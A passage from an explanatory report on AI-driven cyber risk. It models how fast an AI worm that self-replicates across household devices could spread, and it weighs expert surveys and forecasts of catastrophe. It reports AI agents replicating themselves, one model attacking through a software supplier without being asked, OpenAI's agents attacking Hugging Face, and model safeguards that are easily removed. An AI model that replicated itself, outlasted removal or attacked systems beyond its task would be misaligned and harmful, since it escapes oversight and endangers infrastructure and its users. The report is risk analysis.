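| Replicating onto new machines | GLM-5.2 succeeded in four of five trials; small models managed parts of the process |
| Persisting for long periods | No reported test against people trying to remove it |

### Growth against removal

An AI botnet's survival depends partly on whether it can spread faster than people remove it. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days, because parts of the process could take days on weak hardware. By comparison, the number of devices infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled in seconds. At three days per doubling, an AI worm would need about seven weeks to grow from 15 television boxes to 2 million devices.

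Seven weeks gives defenders time to act. When internet providers isolated infected customers during the outbreak of Mirai, an ordinary botnet of household devices, 92 per cent of the infections disappeared in 14 days, according to *Anthropic предупреждает*. At that rate, the number of infections halved about every four days. Under the same treatment, an AI worm that doubled every five days would shrink, and one that doubled every three days would slow to doubling about every two weeks.

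The calculation is crude, and small changes in either rate reverse the result. Mirai's removal rate comes from providers that acted, and a worm could survive on the networks of those that did not. The researchers expect AI botnets to adapt to defensive measures, which no ordinary botnet can do without human help. But a worm would slow down once it had infected the easiest targets. Nobody has measured these effects for an AI worm, so there is no good evidence yet that one could outlast a serious effort to remove it.

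Better-secured devices would slow the worm from the start. Britain already bans easily guessed default passwords on connected devices, and Bailey thinks even misbehaving agents would struggle against hardened equipment. Safeguards inside the models are less promising. Canal said that nothing robust yet stops an open-weight model from acting as a worm, and that almost any method found online for removing a model's safeguards works.

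Computing power would remain a severe limit. A botnet as large as Kimwolf, which infected about 2 million devices, would have roughly the computing power of 40 specialised AI chips, according to *Anthropic предупреждает*. That is a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer uses. If every device resembled the television boxes, the botnet could hold about 130,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, but each copy would have only about one three-thousandth of a chip's power. The copies would be numerous and hard to find, but they would run very slowly. The botnet's operators, or the AI itself, would probably try to reach data-centre processors. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's experiments did not demonstrate this.

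### From a botnet to national damage

A simple botnet can do a lot of damage. In 2016 criminals used the Mirai botnet to flood Sony's PlayStation Network with traffic. The attack also hit Dyn, a company that helped direct internet users to websites, and Amazon, PayPal, Twitter and other services went offline for many people in the United States and parts of Europe. Sony estimated that it lost about $2.7 million in net revenue, according to Engadget. The disruption was very large for a botnet made from household gadgets, and its makers didn't intend most of it, but services came back within the day.

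Even $200 billion, the low end of Amodei's "hundreds of billions", is about 20 times the cost of NotPetya and twice the cost of the week-long American blackout that GovAI modelled. Flooding websites with traffic doesn't damage their data or equipment, so to cause losses on that scale, a botnet would probably have to destroy data on millions of business computers or keep major services offline for weeks despite engineers' efforts to stop it.

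Compromising software suppliers looks like a more efficient way to do that than infecting ovens. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used providers to have global effects. This is more worrying because in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked through a supplier without being asked to. For a sense of scale, CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 cost at most about $5.4 billion, with the supplier helping to repair the machines. An attack that destroyed data could cost much more, but it would have to do at least 37 times as much damage to reach $200 billion.

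A swarm might also write and release an ordinary worm. Sabin mentions that researchers at the security company Calif used AI to help build one that could take over accounts on the Chinese messaging service WeChat and spread to their contacts without anyone clicking. Such a worm does not carry an AI model, so it needs no specialised machines, and switching off the agents that wrote it would not stop it. Tait and Lee's objections therefore do not apply to it. But defenders could study its fixed code, and it would need an exploit good enough to reach millions of important machines.

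OpenAI's agents had no reason to try any of this, because they were trying to get information from Hugging Face, and wrecking the company's servers would have made that harder. In another setting, an agent's task might give it less reason to be careful. An agent that got into the food or water systems that worried Paul Nakasone could accidentally interrupt the supply while looking for a shortcut.

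## Expert surveys and forecasts of the two risks

No AI agent is known to have cut off a city's water, and no terrorist has used AI to black out a region. Because there are no such events to count, researchers have asked people to estimate how likely they are.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked experts to rate both risks on the same scale. They surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds.

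Each expert rated only those of the 24 risks that they claimed to know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable intangible harm such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts rated each risk twice, once assuming that nobody takes new precautions against AI risks and once assuming "pragmatic" precautions that are worth their cost.

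| Risk | Experts claiming knowledge of it | Average chance of catastrophe, no new precautions (95% interval) | With pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

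The 17 per cent is the published 9 per cent plus the 8 percentage points by which precautions reduced it. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems.

These figures don't clearly rank hacking above or below the race. The intervals overlap considerably, and partly different groups of people rated each risk, so a four-point gap may reflect who answered. All the experts were asked which three risks concerned them most. Cyberattacks and weapons was the most common choice, included by 26.8 per cent, while 21.6 per cent included dangerous capabilities. This is a fairer comparison, but it measures concern rather than probability.

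The larger problem is that the study has no figure for hacking alone, because its category also covers autonomous, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An expert who feared an engineered pandemic could have answered 21 per cent while thinking hackers would never cause a catastrophe.

Hacking also appears under other headings. The definition of dangerous capabilities includes skill at cyberattacks, whether used by a criminal or by an AI system unprompted. One expert, commenting on AI pursuing its own goals, expected models by 2030 to do engineering tasks of 40 to 80 hours, enabling "sophisticated, sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". The damage in this loss-of-control scenario would come from hacking.

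### What the study counted as a catastrophe

Most national-scale failures would fall just short of the study's top level, "catastrophic". The scale classes a nationwide internet blackout, or several cities without power, as "severe", one level below. A power failure counts as catastrophic only if it spans several countries or if its cost or death toll is high enough. GovAI estimates that a week-long blackout affecting 100 million Americans would cost $100 billion, which would only just qualify. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion have no level, because the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot test and left a gap below it.

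They raised the threshold because some AI risks were already thought to cost more than $10 billion a year. That suggests the threshold applied to accumulated losses as well as single disasters, and at least some experts read it that way. One expert, commenting on discrimination by AI systems, added up losses across the economy and expected them to exceed $2 billion a year. If cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, as Lukosiute and colleagues estimate, AI would need to raise it by only 4 per cent to add $100 billion over five years. An expert could reasonably call that outcome likely without expecting any blackouts.

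The scale also puts $100 billion in financial losses at the same level as a million deaths, which implies $100,000 per death. American regulators have commonly valued preventing one death at around $10 million. At that value, $100 billion is equivalent to about 10,000 deaths, so the financial threshold is far easier to meet. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels may not match across kinds of harm.

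News coverage of the study blurred this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five risk that AI would acquire dangerous abilities with weapons or do harm that "could kill millions". The first sentence gave no hint that a purely financial loss could count, though the full definition appeared further down. The article also mentioned the previous week's news about the attack on Hugging Face, although the experts had answered at least seven months before that attack.

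### Forecasts of one risk at a time

Other forecasts use narrower questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the worm survey with Halstead and Righetti, regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of its May and June 2026 survey.

Two public forecasting projects have asked specifically about hacking. On the website Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) also concerned the G20, a group of large economies, but required much less damage.

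| Event | Who forecast it | Deadline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | Median AI expert, superforecaster and member of the public | End of 2050 | 62%, 70% and 35% |
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity within five years, if AI progress is slow | Median AI expert | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 0.08%, 1% and 2% |
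| The same catastrophe, if AI progress is rapid | Median AI expert | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 1%, 5% and 10% |
| State-linked, AI-enabled attack that disrupts critical infrastructure in a G20 country | 67 forecasters | Before July 2026 | 4%; did not happen |
| Infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country, widely attributed to an AI cyberattack | 84 forecasters | Before 2025 | 1%; did not happen |

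The 62 per cent is less alarming than it sounds because one plane crash could kill 50 people. Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the cause of such an event, followed by military systems. The errors can happen without an attacker, so this figure too is only partly about hacking.

The institute's survey is still a useful check on the MIT study. Its experts put the chance of such an event by 2031 at one in four, if one happened by 2050 at all. Multiplying that median by their median for an event by 2050 gives a chance of roughly 16 per cent by 2031 for all kinds of AI-driven disaster combined. The MIT panel gave 21 per cent by 2030 for cyberattacks and weapons alone, with the same financial threshold and a death threshold 20,000 times higher. Any single event that met the MIT threshold for deaths or money would also meet the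 institute's, so the two panels can't both be right if they had the same kind of event in mind. The MIT panel may have been far more pessimistic, but given the wording, it seems more likely that many of its members were counting accumulated losses and intangible harm.

The forecasts are much lower for the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The experts' estimate for 2030 is about 12 times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and for the later dates it is five times as high. This partly supports the view that rapid progress is dangerous, which the race argument depends on. But the experts were not asked why progress was rapid, and a single careful developer with a brilliant idea would produce the same scenario as a reckless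 race.

Experts also expect rapid AI progress to raise ordinary cybercrime, though by much less. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI improves slowly and $70 billion if it improves rapidly. Many forecasters were thinking of fraud that uses deepfakes and personalised messages. Criminals could steal the additional $24 billion without interrupting any service.

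The RAND question is the closest of these to the security analysts' concern, and its damage threshold was surprisingly low. An attack had to cause only a two-hour outage or a $1 million loss, provided that it disrupted critical infrastructure, used AI substantially and had a credible link to a state. The question still resolved as no. The attack on Polish energy sites fell within the period but could not have counted, because Poland was not among the 19 eligible countries. Attackers affiliated with Iran disrupted industrial controllers in the United States, but nobody publicly established that they had used AI. The outcome of such a question therefore depends on what investigators can prove as well as what attackers do. The 4 per cent was the final forecast before the question closed, when little time remained for a qualifying attack, so it shows almost no foresight.

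Halstead and Righetti's small survey separates hacking from other dangers better than the MIT study does, but it covers only worms.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI research company Elicit, gave a much shorter timeline after the attack on French supermarkets in October 2026. Tom's Guide reports that he thinks AI-powered attacks could plausibly target the power grid, financial systems, internet infrastructure or water supplies within a year. He presented no evidence for that timeline. He advises people to prepare for two weeks of disruption by storing several weeks' cash and 14 gallons of water per person and, if they can afford it, buying $5,000 of backup power equipment.

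The word "plausible" doesn't specify a probability, and an attack that targets a grid may fail to cut off anyone's power. His advice to store water doesn't show how likely he thinks success is either, because storing water is cheap and also helps after a storm, so it makes sense at a 1 per cent chance as well as at 30 per cent. Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months is also difficult to score because it gives no probability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious and calls the likelihood of losing control of AI uncertain.

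### How the horizon and severity change the ranking

Even people who agreed on every probability could rank the two risks differently. The numbers in this example are invented.

If a $100 billion cyberattack has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, the chance of five years without one is 0.99^5, or about 95.1 per cent. The chance of at least one in those five years is therefore about 4.9 per cent.

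Suppose racing-AI scenarios could end in an irreversible loss, such as people permanently losing control of their future. Suppose also that the chance of this loss is 0.1 per cent a year for the first five years, then rises to 1.5 per cent a year, when AI is much more capable.

| Period | At least one $100 billion attack | Irreversible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 years | 18.2% | 20.7% |

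The attack is about ten times as likely as the irreversible loss over five years, but slightly less likely over 20. A government planning its next budget and a foundation thinking about the next generation could therefore draw opposite conclusions from this table without either being wrong.

Accounting for severity can reverse the ranking even over five years. If the attack is ten times as likely as the irreversible loss, the two risks carry equal expected harm when the loss is ten times as bad, or equivalent to $1 trillion. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so almost anyone who accepted the invented probabilities would have to regard the irreversible loss as the greater danger from the start.

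The 0.1 per cent estimate is open to objection because no past record supports it. If the true figure were one in a million a year, the irreversible loss would have to be nearly 10,000 times as bad as the attack, or roughly $1,000 trillion, to carry the same expected harm. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might say it is not that bad, while someone who counts all future generations would probably say it is, even at one in a billion. The ranking would then depend entirely on the estimate of severity, whatever the evidence about the probability. That is a good reason to distrust a ranking based on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss.

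The institute's experts gave estimates for 2030 from 0.08 to 1 per cent, on either side of the invented 0.5 per cent. The event they forecast is different, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, but that would still be far worse than a $100 billion attack. If these estimates are even roughly right, concern about racing AI doesn't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an infinite loss.

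A ranking of dangers is also not enough to decide where to spend money, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask how easily anyone could reduce each risk. A country might sensibly buy spare transformers first if it knew how to do that but not how to slow a race between superpowers.

### Why the probabilities cannot be added

The MIT study lists competitive dynamics and cyberattacks separately, but Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that competition is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". A race harms people through what it leads to, such as a stolen model or a poorly tested AI system.

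In another example with invented numbers, the next five years have 100 equally likely versions. In ten of them, attackers cause a catastrophe using a model that a company released too early because a rival was about to overtake it. In five more, attackers cause a catastrophe that no race contributed to. In another five, a race ends in loss of control. Catastrophic hacking and a catastrophe caused by racing therefore each have a 15 per cent chance. Adding the two gives 30 per cent because the first ten versions are counted twice, but a catastrophe happens in only 20 of the 100 versions.

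In this example, half of the 20 catastrophes involve both hacking and racing, so it makes more sense to ask what would prevent them than which danger is more plausible. Ending the race would avert 15, including two-thirds of the hacking catastrophes. Perfect defences against human hackers would also avert 15, and might avert more if AI systems that escape control have to break into the same computers.

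The published figures have the same problem. The chance of catastrophe from either dangerous capabilities or cyberattacks and weapons could be anywhere from 21.5 per cent, if one set of events lies wholly inside the other, to 42.5 per cent, if the two sets never overlap. The averages don't show how much they overlap.

Treating all the risks as independent is no better. Saeri and colleagues warn against it because they never asked about the combined chance of catastrophe and the outcomes are probably correlated. Under current practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10 per cent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent.

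One disaster could also make another less likely. Some of the institute's forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into adopting protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. A bad enough cyberattack in 2027, for example, might reduce the risk from an AI race in 2035. It could instead make the race worse if each side blamed the other and rushed to build stronger cyber weapons.

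In a comment on *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), a post announcing the MIT results, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes instead of only AI. If they would change little, AI may be used everywhere without adding much risk of its own. For example, a criminal who attacks a power company in 2030 will probably use AI, just as one today would use a search engine.

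The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the risk, from AI and from all causes, of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 15 per cent from any cause and 10 per cent from AI. The institute also calculated what share of the total risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67 per cent with rapid progress and about 30 per cent with slow progress. Some of the experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, so their answers may partly reflect how common they expect AI to be.

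### How far to trust the numbers

Only two of the forecasts in the second table have reached their deadlines, and neither event happened. This favours the forecasters who gave low probabilities only slightly, because a forecaster who said 1 per cent and one who said 10 per cent would both have expected that result.

Even after the MIT study's five-year period ends, it may not be clear which forecasts were more accurate. Suppose one person thinks the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 is 21 per cent and another thinks it is 2 per cent. If no catastrophe happens, both can reasonably say they were right, because the first gave that outcome a 79 per cent chance and the second gave it 98 per cent.

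The MIT respondents were also not a random sample of people who understand AI or security. Nearly all had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and some had put themselves forward. Of the 826 invited people whose responses the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. People who think AI risk is exaggerated are less likely to make a career of it or to take part in a three-round survey covering 24 AI risks. The survey asked each expert only about their own specialities, which may have raised the figures further, since people tend to specialise in what worries them.

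Hadshar describes the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Saeri and colleagues cite research from that tournament which found that superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy, often gave extreme outcomes significantly lower probabilities than experts did. This gap can vanish for smaller disasters. In the 2026 survey, superforecasters thought an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage was slightly more likely than the experts did, and twice as likely as the public did.

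The format of the MIT question may also have pushed answers up. Psychologists have found that people tend to spread probability across whatever categories they are shown. A respondent with no opinion who divided 100 points evenly among five levels would give every risk a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. The experts' answers varied from risk to risk, so they clearly did more than that. But even with precautions, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5 per cent for all 24 risks, including users' exposure to toxic content. One expert who rated that risk wrote that a catastrophe from toxic content alone was unlikely within five years. The question's format probably accounts for some of the 5 per cent.

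The published figures are averages, so a minority of high estimates can raise them substantially. If three-quarters of the experts on cyberattacks and weapons had said 5 per cent and the rest 69 per cent, the average would be 21 per cent, although none of them had given that figure. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes. It matters a great deal to a government whether 21 per cent reflects broad agreement or is the average of widely different estimates.

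Small details of wording can decide whether an event counts towards a forecast. The institute had asked when the US, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released them.

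People have also underestimated how quickly AI would learn to hack. Halstead and Righetti now think the dates forecast in their worm survey were probably too late, and AISI did not expect any model to complete its hardened range so soon. Forecasts of damage have done better so far, since forecasters on Metaculus and at RAND gave low probabilities to disasters that did not happen. But those forecasts covered periods that ended before ARTEX was released and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so their success is weak evidence about what attackers or AI agents will do with the stronger models that followed.
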